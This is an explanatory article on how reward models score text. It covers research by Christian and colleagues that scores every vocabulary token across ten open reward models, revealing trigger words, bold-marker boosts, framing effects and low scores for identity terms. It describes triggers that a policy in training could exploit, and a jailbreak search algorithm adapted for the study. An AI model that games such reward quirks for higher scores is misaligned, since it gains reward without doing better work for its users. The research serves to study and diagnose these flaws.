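# Reward model architecture and sensitivity to particular words and phrases

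## How a reward model turns text into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number representing how good, or how preferred, the response is. Developers use this number to choose among candidate responses and, more importantly, to train another language model, called the policy, to produce responses that score highly. This training is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they choose. Developers then train the policy using scores from the reward model, which can score far more responses than people could read.

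How well a policy learns from a reward model depends on how accurately the model scores responses. Some tokens, words and phrases, called triggers here, shift the score by more than their meaning warrants. If a trigger raises the score, a policy in training will tend to produce it more often, whether or not the responses improve.

Triggers also differ between reward models. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, ran ten open models through the same test and found them far from interchangeable, although their developers had trained them for much the same purpose. The differences could come from the preference data or from the architecture, meaning the language model a developer started from and how it produces a score. Telling these causes apart takes some knowledge of how a reward model turns text into a score.

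### From text to tokens

Almost every reward model begins as a language model, called its base model, that has already learned from a large body of text and often from examples of following instructions. Language models operate on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. A tokeniser cuts the text into these pieces and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. In an example from the *Llama 2* page of the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers software library, "Hello this is a test" becomes 1, 15043, 445, 338, 263 and 1243. The 1 marks the beginning of the sequence, and each of the other numbers stands for one word.

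Llama 2, an older family of models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Christian and colleagues count about 128,000 for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma, Google's family of open models. Most entries are not English words. They include word fragments, other scripts, computer code, emoji, whitespace and control tokens. A single word can also have several entries, because tokens that differ only in capitalization or a leading space are separate. When Christian and colleagues asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model with two billion parameters scored "LOVE" at 4.562 and the two lower-case tokens for "love" at 4.344 and 4.312. The differences are small, but the three tokens are separate inputs to the network, so testing one spelling does not necessarily test the others.

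A reward model takes the prompt and response as one sequence, with control tokens that mark who is speaking. The chat template determines how these tokens are placed, and it can differ even between closely related models. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* guide compares two models built from the base model Mistral-7B. One encloses the user's message in a pair of instruction markers, and the other puts a role marker before each turn. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers, and a doubled start or end marker can also hurt performance. Reward models built from chat models have the same problem. The example code from Skywork, a developer of open reward models, includes a reminder to remove a duplicated start marker when the text is prepared in a certain way. Because the model scores the whole formatted sequence, two researchers who send the same words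 through different templates may get different scores.

### From tokens to one vector

The network first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors in turn. The default Llama 2 configuration has 32 layers, and each vector contains 4,096 numbers. The vector that comes out of the stack for a token is that token's hidden state.

The layers pass information between positions through a mechanism called attention. In these language models, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so only the last position has access to the entire prompt and response. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) gives this as the reason for taking the hidden state there, and compares that choice with alternatives such as averaging the hidden states over all positions or combining the first with the last. The last token remains the usual choice. According to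 *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the standard recipe uses only the output at the last position, both in training and in use.

The model computes the score from the vector at the last token. This token is usually an end-of-sequence marker, the same for every response, so differences between responses can reach that position only through attention. A phrase in the middle of a response affects the score only by changing this final vector, which the rest of the text also shapes. The network doesn't score each phrase separately and add up the results. The same phrase can therefore have a large effect in one response and hardly any in another, so a single example is weak evidence about a phrase.

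Software sometimes misidentifies the last token. It scores many sequences at once and adds padding to bring the shorter ones up to a common length, so it has to find the last token that is not padding. One way is to count the real tokens, which works if the padding comes after the text. Sun's *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`*, a correction to one classifier in the Transformers library, describes how the code picked an earlier token when the padding came first and returned "silently wrong" outputs. Such an error raises no warning, and from the outside it could look like an odd sensitivity to wording.

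### The scalar head

A language model usually computes a score for each possible next token by multiplying the hidden state by a large matrix, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. In the version of Llama 2 with 4,096-entry hidden states, this matrix holds about 131 million numbers. The most common type of reward model replaces it with a single row, called the scalar head. A model that computes its score this way is an explicit reward model. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining the insides of reward models, needed a new design because the tools for language models return results token by token, and a reward has no token attached to it.

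If x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last real token and u the row of numbers in the head, the score is

r(x, y) = u · h

The dot means multiplying each entry of u by the matching entry of h and adding the products. Many implementations also add a constant. *CRISP* (2026), which trains two reward models built on versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, is typical of current practice. Each model's head starts from random values, the score has no upper or lower limit, and training adjusts the whole network, including the head.

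If a phrase changes the hidden state from h to h′, the score changes by u · (h′ − h), and any constant in the head cancels. A phrase can change the hidden state a lot without changing the score, if the change lies in directions to which u gives no weight. The score's sensitivity to a phrase therefore depends on how far the phrase shifts the hidden state and how much of that shift lies along u. The base model mostly determines the first, at least initially, and preference training determines the second.

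The base model's contribution is easiest to see when training leaves it unchanged. *OR Else* (2026) uses a frozen Llama model with one billion parameters and trains only a head, which has two small layers and about a million parameters in total. The head can only reweight what is in the hidden state, so any distinction this reward model draws must already be available there. When developers train the whole network, the hidden states can change too, but they start from the same place. Before reward training begins, the base model has already processed vast amounts of text, and its hidden states separate praise from abuse and formal from casual writing. The head starts out random, with no information about preferences.

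A reward model can also inherit word preferences from the language model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that reward models built on Llama favour words of agency (roughly, achievement and getting things done), while those built on Gemma favour words of communion (closeness to others). It also found the same difference in the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words.

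### Scores without a scalar head

There are other ways to get a score out of a language model. One is to leave the language model as it is and read the score from the probabilities it assigns. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, write this as

r(x, y) = β ln [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

where π(y|x) is the probability that the trained model gives to the response, π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a reference model, usually the model as it was before preference training, and β is a fixed positive number. A language model used in this fashion is an implicit reward model. With β at 0.1, a response that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference scores 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23. Before any training the two models are identical, so every response scores exactly zero. The probability of a response is the product of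 the probabilities of its tokens, and its logarithm is a sum with a separate term for each token, which is why these rewards react to wording differently from a scalar head.

A generative reward model is a language model prompted to give a judgement in words. The prompt may ask it to compare two responses. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reprints a well-known prompt that tells the model to explain its comparison and then name answer A, answer B or a tie. The prompt also tells the model not to let length, order or the names of the assistants influence the verdict, because its designers were worried about sensitivity to these features. Alternatively, the prompt can ask whether a single response is good, and the probability of the token "Yes" becomes the score. Neither method requires adding a layer to the language model.

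Explicit reward models remain the default, and some of them use more elaborate heads, with several outputs for separate qualities for example.

### Training on pairs

People find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to give consistent marks out of ten from one day to the next. The training data therefore consist of preference pairs, each containing two responses to one prompt and a label for the preferred one. The labels come from human annotators, a language model with careful instructions, or both.

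To turn choices into scores, developers rely on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item A beats item B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If one writes each strength as e raised to the power of a score r, and divides top and bottom by the winner's term, the expression becomes

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

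The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so equal scores give one half.

Training then makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a pair with preferred response y⁺ and rejected response y⁻, the Bradley–Terry loss is

L = −ln σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

and training adjusts the network to make the average of L over all pairs small. The same loss serves for explicit and implicit reward models, with the appropriate r put in.

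Numbers make it plainer. Say the better of two responses scores 2.0 and the weaker one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that people will choose the better response 82 times in 100. The loss is 0.20. Now somebody adds a phrase to the weaker response that leaves its quality as it was but lifts its score to 2.5. The difference is now −0.5, the predicted probability of the right choice falls to 0.38, and the loss rises to 0.97. (For two equal scores it would be 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2.)

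How much a pair changes the network during training also depends on the difference between its two scores. The slope of the loss contains the factor 1 − σ(difference), which is 0.18 for the pair before the phrase is added and 0.62 afterward. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or scores almost equally produce large adjustments, and, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out, the adjustment vanishes as the model grows confident. This is efficient, but it can leave the model relying on a misleading phrase. If a certain phrase occurs mostly in preferred responses, a model that raises the score for the phrase ranks those pairs correctly. The loss on them becomes small, so they do little to teach the model what actually made the responses better. Pairs with the phrase in the rejected response would correct the habit, but the training data may contain few of them.

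### What a score does not mean

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that a reward model is trained on pairs of responses but then used to score single responses. Users see only a number, and the training loss doesn't justify reading that number as a measurement on a fixed scale, like a temperature.

The zero point of the scores is arbitrary. Adding 100 to every score leaves the differences between scores, and therefore the loss, unchanged. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the model could even add a different amount for each prompt without changing the loss. A response that scores 3 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another, even when the same reward model produced both scores.

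The spread of the scores also depends on how training went. In principle, the loss fixes a unit, so that a difference of 1 multiplies the odds of being chosen by e, about 2.7. But if a model already ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every score lowers the loss further without changing any ranking. Disagreement in the labels and the end of training stop this growth, and the length of training varies. Lambert reports that a single pass over the data is most common, to guard against overfitting, while *CRISP* uses two passes and *OR Else* uses three.

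Skywork publishes an example that shows both problems. The prompt is an arithmetic problem in which Jane has 12 apples, gives 4 away, buys 1 more and splits them equally among herself and her 2 siblings. One response correctly gives 3 apples each. The other leaves Jane out of the split and gives 4.5. Skywork scored both responses with two of its reward models, which it had trained on the same set of about 80,000 preference pairs.

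| Reward model | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion parameters, from Gemma 2 | 0.5625 | −8.5 | 9.0625 |
| 8 billion parameters, from Llama 3.1 | 13.6875 | −9.1875 | 22.875 |

The two models rank the answers in the same order, and for practical purposes with equal confidence, since both score differences correspond to a probability above 0.999. The right answer scores less than 1 on the Gemma-based model and almost 14 on the Llama-based model, but the lower score doesn't mean that the Gemma-based model rates the answer as poor. The gap between the answers is also about two and a half times as wide on the Llama-based model, which doesn't make that model two and a half times as sensitive to arithmetic. A phrase worth 2 points would cover 22% of the gap on the Gemma-based model and 9% on the Llama-based model.

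Developers can centre a reward model's scores on zero. According to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's library for training with rewards, a common method is to subtract the model's average score. Adding a loss term that penalises the squared sum of the two scores in each pair has much the same effect during training, though the library leaves this term off by default. Neither method equalises the spread of scores between models.

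### Measuring the effect of a trigger

The effect of a phrase on a given response is the score with the phrase minus the score without it:

effect = r(x, y with the phrase) − r(x, y)

In the worked example, the effect is 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. Both scores are for the same prompt, so any constant the model adds for that prompt cancels out, and the zero point doesn't matter. Adding 2.0 to a response's score multiplies its odds of being preferred by e², about 7.4, whichever response it is compared with. The effect depends on the surrounding text, so researchers usually average it over many prompts and responses. Any addition also makes the response longer, so a sensible control is to add a neutral phrase of similar length in the same place.

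The scale of the scores still makes it hard to tell whether one reward model is more sensitive than another. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by reporting reward differences separately for each training set-up and using one shared reward model whenever it compares policies. This approach doesn't work for comparing the reward models themselves, so studies that do that convert the scores into another form.

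Ranks are the simplest way to compare scores between models. Christian and colleagues sort the tokens in each model's vocabulary by score, and a token's rank does not change if all scores double or shift by the same amount. Gemma's list is twice as long as Llama 3's, so ranks are easier to compare as fractions of the list's length. However, ranks don't show whether neighbouring tokens have nearly equal or very different scores. Another option is to divide each effect by the standard deviation of the model's scores, a measure of how widely they spread over some set of responses. This preserves distances, but the result depends on the set. If the set mixes excellent responses with gibberish, the scores spread widely and every effect looks small.

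The third option is to measure accuracy, the share of response pairs with a known ranking that the reward model ranks correctly. Razin and colleagues count a tie as half correct. A researcher can measure accuracy before and after adding a phrase to the weaker responses and report the drop. This measure doesn't depend on the units of the model's scores, and it directly tests the model's job of ranking responses.

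All of these measure sensitivity, but none can establish that a sensitivity is a fault, because a reward model that ignored words would be useless. In the one-word test, "love" scores near the top and insults near the bottom, as they should. The two answers about Jane's apples differ only in a few words and figures in the last step, and the resulting drop of 9 or 23 points is what a developer would hope for. On the other hand, the lowest-scoring tokens in the Gemma-based model with two billion parameters include "pathologist", at −9.250, close to "killers" at −9.312. "Pathologist" is an odd answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, but so are most of the other 256,000 tokens, and it is hard to see what in the word's meaning would explain such a low score.

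A test needs a pair of responses whose correct ranking is known independently of the reward model. One way to get such a pair is to use arithmetic. Adding "I have checked every step" to the wrong answer about the apples doesn't make it right, so it should still score lower than the correct answer. Another way is to add something to a response that has no bearing on its quality. The two versions should then score the same, and any consistent difference counts against the model.

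The choice of pairs affects how serious a trigger appears. A phrase that adds 2 points reverses the ranking of the two responses that scored 2.0 and 0.5, but it would not change the order of the apple answers with either Skywork model. If a test used only such easy pairs, accuracy would not change and the phrase would go undetected. Reversals occur where the two scores are close. People will often disagree about these pairs too, so the known ranking that the test depends on is hardest to get for them.

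## Scoring every token in the vocabulary of ten reward models

Exhaustive token search submits every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete response and sorts the results by score, which is possible because the vocabulary is finite. Researchers looking for triggers usually start with a list of candidates, such as flattery or bullet points, and can find only what is on the list. Exhaustive search removes that limit for very short responses. Christian and colleagues based the method loosely on an idea from the programmer Bruce Dawson, who had pointed out that there are only four billion 32-bit floating-point numbers, so anyone testing a mathematical function might as well try them all.

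### The procedure

The prompt has to be one that a single word can answer. Christian and colleagues chose "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", which also calls for a value judgement. They put the question into each model's chat template, inserted every token in the vocabulary in turn as the assistant's entire reply, and recorded each score.

Each token needs its own run through the network. Scoring every token with all ten models takes roughly 1.8 million runs for one prompt, which is feasible. Scoring every two-token response would take about 66 billion runs on a single Gemma-based model, so the exhaustive search stops at one token. Because the search covers the whole vocabulary rather than a sample, the top-ranked token is certain to be the highest-scoring one-token response.

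A test that uses less compute is to give a language model the same question and look at its probabilities for the next token, which takes one run. Christian and colleagues tried this and found the lists messier, with words like "The" and "A" near the top. These words rank high because a language model predicts how a reply begins, and many replies begin with "The", whereas the reward model scores each token as the whole reply.

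The ten models came from the January 2025 leaderboard of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. Nine were in the top twenty, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with two billion parameters.

| Developer | Base model | Parameters (billions) | RewardBench rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| nicolinho | Gemma 2 | 27 | 2 |
| Skywork (version 0.2) | Gemma 2 | 27 | 3 |
| Skywork (first version) | Gemma 2 | 27 | 5 |
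| Skywork (version 0.2) | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 10 |
| nicolinho | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 11 |
| LxzGordon | Llama 3.1 | 8 | 12 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3 | 8 | 17 |
| Ray2333 | Llama 3.2 | 3 | 19 |
| RLHFlow | Llama 3 | 8 | 20 |
| Ray2333 | Gemma 2 | 2 | 31 |

The ten models are less varied than they look. They come from five developers and use two families of base model, and all but one of the Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters. Some have heads more complex than a single row of numbers.

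### What the lists contain

These are some of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens for the smallest model, Ray2333's Gemma-based one. The bottom of the full list also contains slurs, obscenities and words for sexual violence.

| Near the top | Score | Near the bottom | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.562 | pathologist | −9.250 |
| felicity | 4.469 | killers | −9.312 |
| sonder | 4.219 | massacres | −9.312 |
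| Wonder | 4.188 | ransomware | −9.375 |
| HOPE | 4.156 | murdering | −9.438 |
| miraculous | 3.875 | murderers | −9.500 |
| miracle | 3.859 | Hitler | −9.562 |

Besides "pathologist", one surprise here is "sonder", which developers probably didn't mean to reward. The writer John Koenig invented the word in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own.

Some of the fine detail in such lists is an effect of rounding. The scores in the table move in steps of 1/64 below 4, 1/32 between 4 and 8, and 1/16 beyond 8, as a common 16-bit number format would produce. Many tokens must therefore tie, and neighbours may differ by the smallest amount the format can express. "Miraculous" scores exactly one step above "miracle", so the pair is poor evidence that emotional content affects this model's scores more than grammar does. Christian and colleagues cite it as a sign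 of this because the question asks for a noun. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, a follow-up by largely the same authors, gives better support for the general point. It re-analyses the 2025 scores with verbs and adjectives included and finds trends consistent with those for nouns alone.

### How much the models disagree

Some pairs of models agree closely. The newer of Skywork's two Gemma-based models and nicolinho's Gemma-based model have the same top twelve tokens in the same order, six spellings of "love" followed by six of "joy". The top tokens for Skywork's Llama-based model are "LIFE" and "LOVE", followed by "disputed" and "opinion", which could be read as declining to answer the question. For Ray2333's larger Llama-based model, the second-highest token is a control token that marks the end of the text, which would make a nearly empty reply, and the sixth is ".Nullable",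 a fragment of computer code.

The lists differ even more at the bottom. Even the two Gemma-based models with identical top twelves have different lowest-scoring tokens. The lowest twenty for Skywork's model mostly concern sexual abuse and other violence, while those for nicolinho's include "semesters", "airlines" and "glanced". These three words are bad answers to the question, but there is no obvious reason for them to score below a quarter of a million other bad answers.

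Christian and colleagues measured the disagreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Because Gemma-based and Llama-based models have different token lists, the cleanest figure comes from 7,530 names of things, people and concepts that all ten models scored. The average τ between two models was 0.55, which means that two models agree about which of two randomly chosen items is better roughly 78 times in 100. That is far above chance, but people treat these models as substitutes for one another because their benchmark results are similar.

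It is less clear why the models disagree. According to the follow-up, the choice between Gemma and Llama accounts for a little over a quarter of the variance in how differently models rank tokens. The lowest-scoring tokens for Ray2333's small Gemma-based model are mostly words for harm, along with slurs, whereas those for the same developer's small Llama-based model are mostly fragments of code, with ".assertFalse" last at −11.43. In the 2025 paper, Christian and colleagues suggest that the first list reflects a harmlessness objective (teaching a model to reject offensive or dangerous responses) and the second a helpfulness objective. But the follow-up reports that the developer trained both models on the same preference data. If so, a difference in training objectives can't explain the contrast, and the base model is the more likely source.

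### High scores spread out and low scores bunch together

The ten models use different scales, but all of their score distributions are positively skewed, with most tokens near the low end and a thin tail of higher scores. In Ray2333's small Llama-based model, for example, the 22 highest-scoring tokens range from 3.36 down to 2.16, a spread of 1.2 points, while the 22 lowest span only 0.75 points.

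Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models discriminate more finely among good responses than among bad ones. Their stronger evidence comes from published lists of positive and negative words. Positive words scored higher than negative ones, as they should, but their scores were also more spread out, so a model of this kind distinguishes more between "hope" and "bliss" than between two words for calamities. The skew in scores across the whole vocabulary doesn't establish the conclusion on its own, because nearly every token is a useless answer to the question, and even an ideal scorer would give most tokens low scores and a few tokens high ones.

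The asymmetry may come from the training data. Preference pairs mostly contain responses that a language model wrote as serious attempts to answer, and pairs in which both responses are appalling are probably rare. Training would then do little to teach a reward model which of two appalling responses is worse. Christian and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would also fit the rankings from nicolinho's and Skywork's models, which are similar for the highest-scoring tokens but differ for the lowest-scoring ones.

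### Asking for the worst thing

The researchers repeated the search with "best" in place of "greatest", which changed little, and then with "worst". With "worst", negative words moved up, as expected if the scores depend on the question. Negative words now also had the more widely spread scores, while the scores of positive words bunched together. So the models discriminate more finely among whichever words match the question, whether positive or negative. Christian and colleagues compare this to framing effects in people, whose judgements shift with the wording of a choice.

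Plotting every token's "best" score against its "worst" score produces a funnel. Many tokens score badly on both questions. Some score well on one and badly on the other, with words like "love" and "joy" at one extreme and "war" and "death" at the other. A small group scores well on both. It includes words that avoid committing to an answer ("depends", "disputed", "subjective" and "impossible") and also "sonder". The models are therefore not simply ranking things from good to bad, since that would make the list for "worst" the reverse of the list for "greatest".

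The evasive words in these lists come closest to being general-purpose triggers. "Subjective" is a defensible reply to either question, so its high scores aren't clearly an error. But if a word scores well on opposite questions, a policy could learn to produce it almost regardless of the question.

### Common words

Christian and colleagues next tested whether a word's score was related to the logarithm of its frequency in the British National Corpus, a large sample of written and spoken English. More frequent words had significantly higher scores on all ten models for "best", on eight for "greatest" and on seven for "worst".

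Positive words are more frequent in English than negative ones, so the result for "best" and "greatest" could occur even if the models had no preference for frequent words. The researchers therefore repeated the test, controlling for each word's sentiment.

| Prompt | Models with the effect | With sentiment held constant |
|---|---|---|
| best | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| greatest | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
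| worst | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

They write, accurately, that the adjustment did not abolish the effect and made it more pronounced for the negative question, but they give too little weight to the first row. For "best", sentiment seems to account for most of the apparent frequency effect. For "worst", the adjustment strengthens the effect because common words tend to be positive and positive words are wrong answers to that question, so sentiment had been hiding part of it. Over the three prompts, the number of significant results falls from 25 of 30 tests to 15, so sentiment doesn't explain the whole effect. But this count doesn't measure the size of what remains, and in a sample of many words even a slight trend can be significant. Rare words also differ from common ones in other ways. For instance, they are more technical, which would make them worse answers to all three questions.

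Christian and colleagues call this a "mere-exposure effect", after the psychologist Robert Zajonc's finding that people come to like what they see often. They suggest it may arise because the reward model retains the base model's information about how probable each word is. During RLHF, developers usually add a penalty that keeps the policy close to the language model it started from. This penalty already favours probable words. If the reward does too, both push the policy toward common wording, and the researchers think this may be one reason chatbots can sound so generic.

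### Words for groups of people

Ray2333's small Llama-based model scored roughly 128,000 tokens for "greatest", and "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score, −11.31. "Jihadists" scored slightly higher, at −11.06. Terms for racial, religious and sexual minorities also rank near the bottom for other models, among slurs and words for violent crime.

Many of these terms also score near the bottom as answers to "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" This is evidence against the models rating these groups as bad, since a model that did would give their names high scores on that question. When Christian and colleagues add the "best" and "worst" scores together, "Jews" has the lowest total for Ray2333's Gemma-based model, with "Africans" and "Asians" close by. "Germans" and two spellings of "whites" are in the same part of the list. On some of the Llama-based models, that part includes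 "Republicans" or "Democrats". These words all name groups of people, and the models give such names low scores whether the question asks for the best thing or the worst.

For "worst", a developer would want "Jews" to score low because it is a hateful answer. The right score is less clear for "greatest", where naming any ethnic group would be strange and possibly sinister. The one-word format makes these terms look worse than they would in an ordinary sentence about, say, a religious holiday. But the terms also score low relative to other strange replies, which the format doesn't explain.

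Christian and colleagues attribute the low scores to harmlessness training. Preference data contain many pairs in which the annotator rejects an abusive response. Abusive text often mentions minorities, and if harmless text rarely does, a reward model can lower its loss by penalising any mention of them. Hate speech researchers have documented the same failure in their classifiers, which flagged innocent sentences because they contained "Muslim" or "mosque". A policy trained on such scores would probably learn to avoid mentioning these groups at all, even in friendly contexts, which Christian and colleagues call linguistic erasure.

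This explanation is a plausible conjecture. Christian and colleagues did not check how often identity terms appear in rejected responses in the training data, and they complain that poor documentation makes it difficult to trace a behaviour to a developer's decision. The base models are another possible source, since their developers had already trained the chat versions to avoid offensive content. However, when the researchers added up the "best" and "worst" log-probabilities from Gemma language models, taboo words did not cluster at the bottom as they do in the reward models' lists. This is only weak evidence that reward training is the source, because the bottom of a language model's list is full of tokens that would never begin an English reply, and these could easily crowd out taboo words.

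### A comparison with human rankings

All of these results come from comparing models with each other or with a researcher's common sense. To compare the models with an outside standard, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website where visitors see two entries drawn from Wikipedia, with pictures, and choose which they rank higher. The site converts the choices into ratings with the Elo system from chess, in which a win counts for more against a highly rated opponent. The data included about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users.

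Many items are phrases, such as "Sliced bread" or "Freedom of the press", so the researchers stopped asking for a one-word answer. They asked "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" and had every reward model score every item.

The average τ between a model's ranking and the human ranking from the website was 0.29, which corresponds to agreement on about 65 pairs in 100. The values ranged from 0.22 to 0.39. The models' rankings were much closer to one another, with a τ of 0.55, than any of them was to the human ranking. Five of the ten models ranked "Unconditional love" first. The top item was "Sports bra" for Ray2333's larger Llama-based model and "Gödel, Escher, Bach", a book about mathematics, art and music, for RLHFlow's model.

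Agreement was also better among good things than among bad ones. Within the 100 items people ranked highest, τ was 0.19, and within the 100 lowest it was 0.08, barely better than chance. Both figures are bound to be low because items ranked so close together are hard to order, but the gap between them matches the asymmetry in the token search. People ranked the Holocaust last of all 7,530 items, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

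The largest individual differences fall into a few groups.

| Item | Human rank | Average model rank |
|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Gravity | 7 | 320 |
| Computer | 95.5 | 1,352.5 |
| Electronics | 78 | 3,966 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | about 203 | 6,591 |

Christian and colleagues say that the models undervalue nature and technology. The undervaluing is mild for the universe and gravity, since rank 320 is still in the top 5%. It is more serious in the last two rows. "Black people" falls from the top 3% to the bottom eighth of the list, and unlike most of the one-token evidence, this result can be compared with a human benchmark.

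The benchmark has weaknesses, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The visitors are not a representative sample and have no incentive to answer truthfully. They see pictures and choose which of two things they prefer, while the models score an answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. A person might rank sex above electronics without thinking it a suitable reply from a chatbot. The number of comparisons per item ranges from 3,195 for "Evolution" to 6 for the rapper Mac Miller, so some of the human ranks are little better than guesses. These problems would lower any reward model's agreement with the visitors, but they don't obviously explain why the average model ranks "Black people" more than 6,000 places lower than the visitors did.

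### Longer responses

There are too many longer responses to score them all, so Christian and colleagues used a guided search. They adapted Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that other researchers had designed to find strings of characters that make a chatbot ignore its safety training. It starts with an arbitrary string of tokens, whose length stays fixed. It uses the gradient, the same quantity that guides training, to estimate which single-token swaps would move the score in the desired direction. It then tries a batch of those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats the process. The search can get stuck. On very short strings, the original version also tends to cycle through the same candidates, so the researchers borrowed a fix from a later variant. Unlike the exhaustive search, this one can't guarantee that it finds the highest or lowest possible score.

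They ran the short searches on Ray2333's Gemma-based model. The best two- or three-token response to the "greatest" question scored 9.445, about twice the score of "LOVE" alone. Longer strings raised the best score only slightly, to 9.680. The lowest score kept falling as strings got longer, from −12.586 with three tokens to −16.969 with a long string of code fragments.

Several patterns from the one-token lists recurred. Code scored badly whatever the question. Replies that stressed subjectivity scored well on both the "best" and "worst" questions, especially "worst". "Jews" appeared in low-scoring strings for the "greatest" and "worst" questions.

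The short searches also show the framing effect more clearly. The best reply to the "worst" question scored only 4.555, compared with 9.445 for "greatest". A different constant added to the scores for each prompt can't easily explain this gap, because it would have shifted the lowest scores too, and those were almost the same for the two questions, at −12.539 and −12.586. A more natural interpretation is that this model doesn't give its highest scores to grim answers, even when the question calls for one.

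Christian and colleagues point out that the winning strings are full of emojis and mostly ungrammatical. They say less about the pairs of asterisks in the best short replies, which may matter more for the study of triggers. These asterisks turn text bold in Markdown, a simple formatting language that chatbots use. "LOVE" alone scores 4.562, and "LOVE" between two bold markers scores 9.047. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds here, the asterisks multiply the odds of winning a comparison by almost 90 without changing the answer. The comparison has no control with neutral symbols in the same places, so part of the gain might come from the extra length alone. However, Gemma's own chat model of this size gives the bold marker the second-highest probability as a first token for the same question, which hints that the formatting itself may matter.

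### How much a one-token score can show

Reward models are rarely trained or used on one-token replies, which limits what these scores can show. Preference pairs usually contain sentences or paragraphs, so the score for a reply consisting only of ".assertFalse" is an extrapolation far from the training data. The one-token format also gives each token an influence it would rarely have in normal use, because the hidden state at the end of the reply reflects only that token and the prompt. A token that changes the score by ten points here might change it by a tenth of a point in the middle of an essay.

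Christian and colleagues accept much of this. They write that one-token replies strongly limit interpretation, and that it remains unclear how these scores affect RLHF. The policy in training will almost never answer a question with a piece of test code, so the bottom of the list may have no practical consequences. The top of the list is more relevant, because training pushes the policy towards it.

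The follow-up replies that longer responses replicate the one-token results, and cites the guided searches as preliminary evidence. The evidence is indeed preliminary, since the only reward model the 2025 paper names for those searches is the smallest of the ten, and the strings they found are gibberish. The searches show that the patterns hold in longer strings, but not whether they hold in the fluent prose a policy would produce. Testing that requires an experiment that adds a phrase to an ordinary response.

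The result might also depend on one peculiar question. The follow-up extends the original three prompts to 54 by combining three adjectives, three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of requesting a short answer, in a positive and a negative version. On average across these variants, Gemma-based and Llama-based models showed the same differences in the kinds of value word they rank highly, which rules out an accident of phrasing. The findings may still be particular to the topic, because all 54 prompts ask for the best or the worst thing there is.

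Models with different tokenisers are difficult to compare because their vocabularies only partly overlap. Gemma and Llama share 85,517 tokens, about a third of Gemma's vocabulary and two thirds of Llama's. Christian and colleagues therefore include a second set of lists restricted to the shared tokens. "Felicity" and "sonder", two of the most distinctive words at the top for Ray2333's Gemma-based model, are missing from these lists because Llama has no single token for them. They could not have appeared in the Llama lists either, so their absence there isn't evidence that a Llama-based model would score them low.

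Reward models can score any string, so the comparison need not be limited to single tokens. The follow-up study used fixed lists of words from dictionaries that psychologists had compiled and validated. All ten models scored the same words, including those that one tokeniser or the other splits into pieces. This makes the comparison fair across model families, but it loses the method's main advantage, which is finding words that nobody thought to test, such as "sonder".

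## Gemma and Llama reward models trained on the same preferences

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, the follow-up to the token search, reports that Ray2333's two smallest reward models were trained on the same preference data. But when the prompt asks for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gives its highest score to "LOVE" and the Llama-based model to "freedom".

The contrast is smaller than it sounds, because the Llama-based model scores "freedom" only slightly above "LOVE", at 3.359 against 3.250. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, "freedom" would win about 53 comparisons in 100. Most of the difference comes from the Gemma-based model, where no spelling of "freedom" is among the twenty highest-scoring tokens.

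Skywork's Gemma and Llama models also share a developer and a set of preferences, but their top tokens differ less clearly. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Gemma-based model is over three times as large as the Llama-based one and was trained with half the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training). A difference between the two could therefore come from the base model, the size or the learning rate.

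Skywork's data also isn't neutral between the families. Nearly 73% of the pairs come from Magpie, a collection of synthetic conversations. Llama models wrote the responses, and RLHFlow's reward model, itself built on Llama 3, picked the preferred one. Any bias this introduces is presumably towards the preferences of Llama models, so it can't explain why a Gemma-based model would end up with different ones.

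### How much of the disagreement follows the base model

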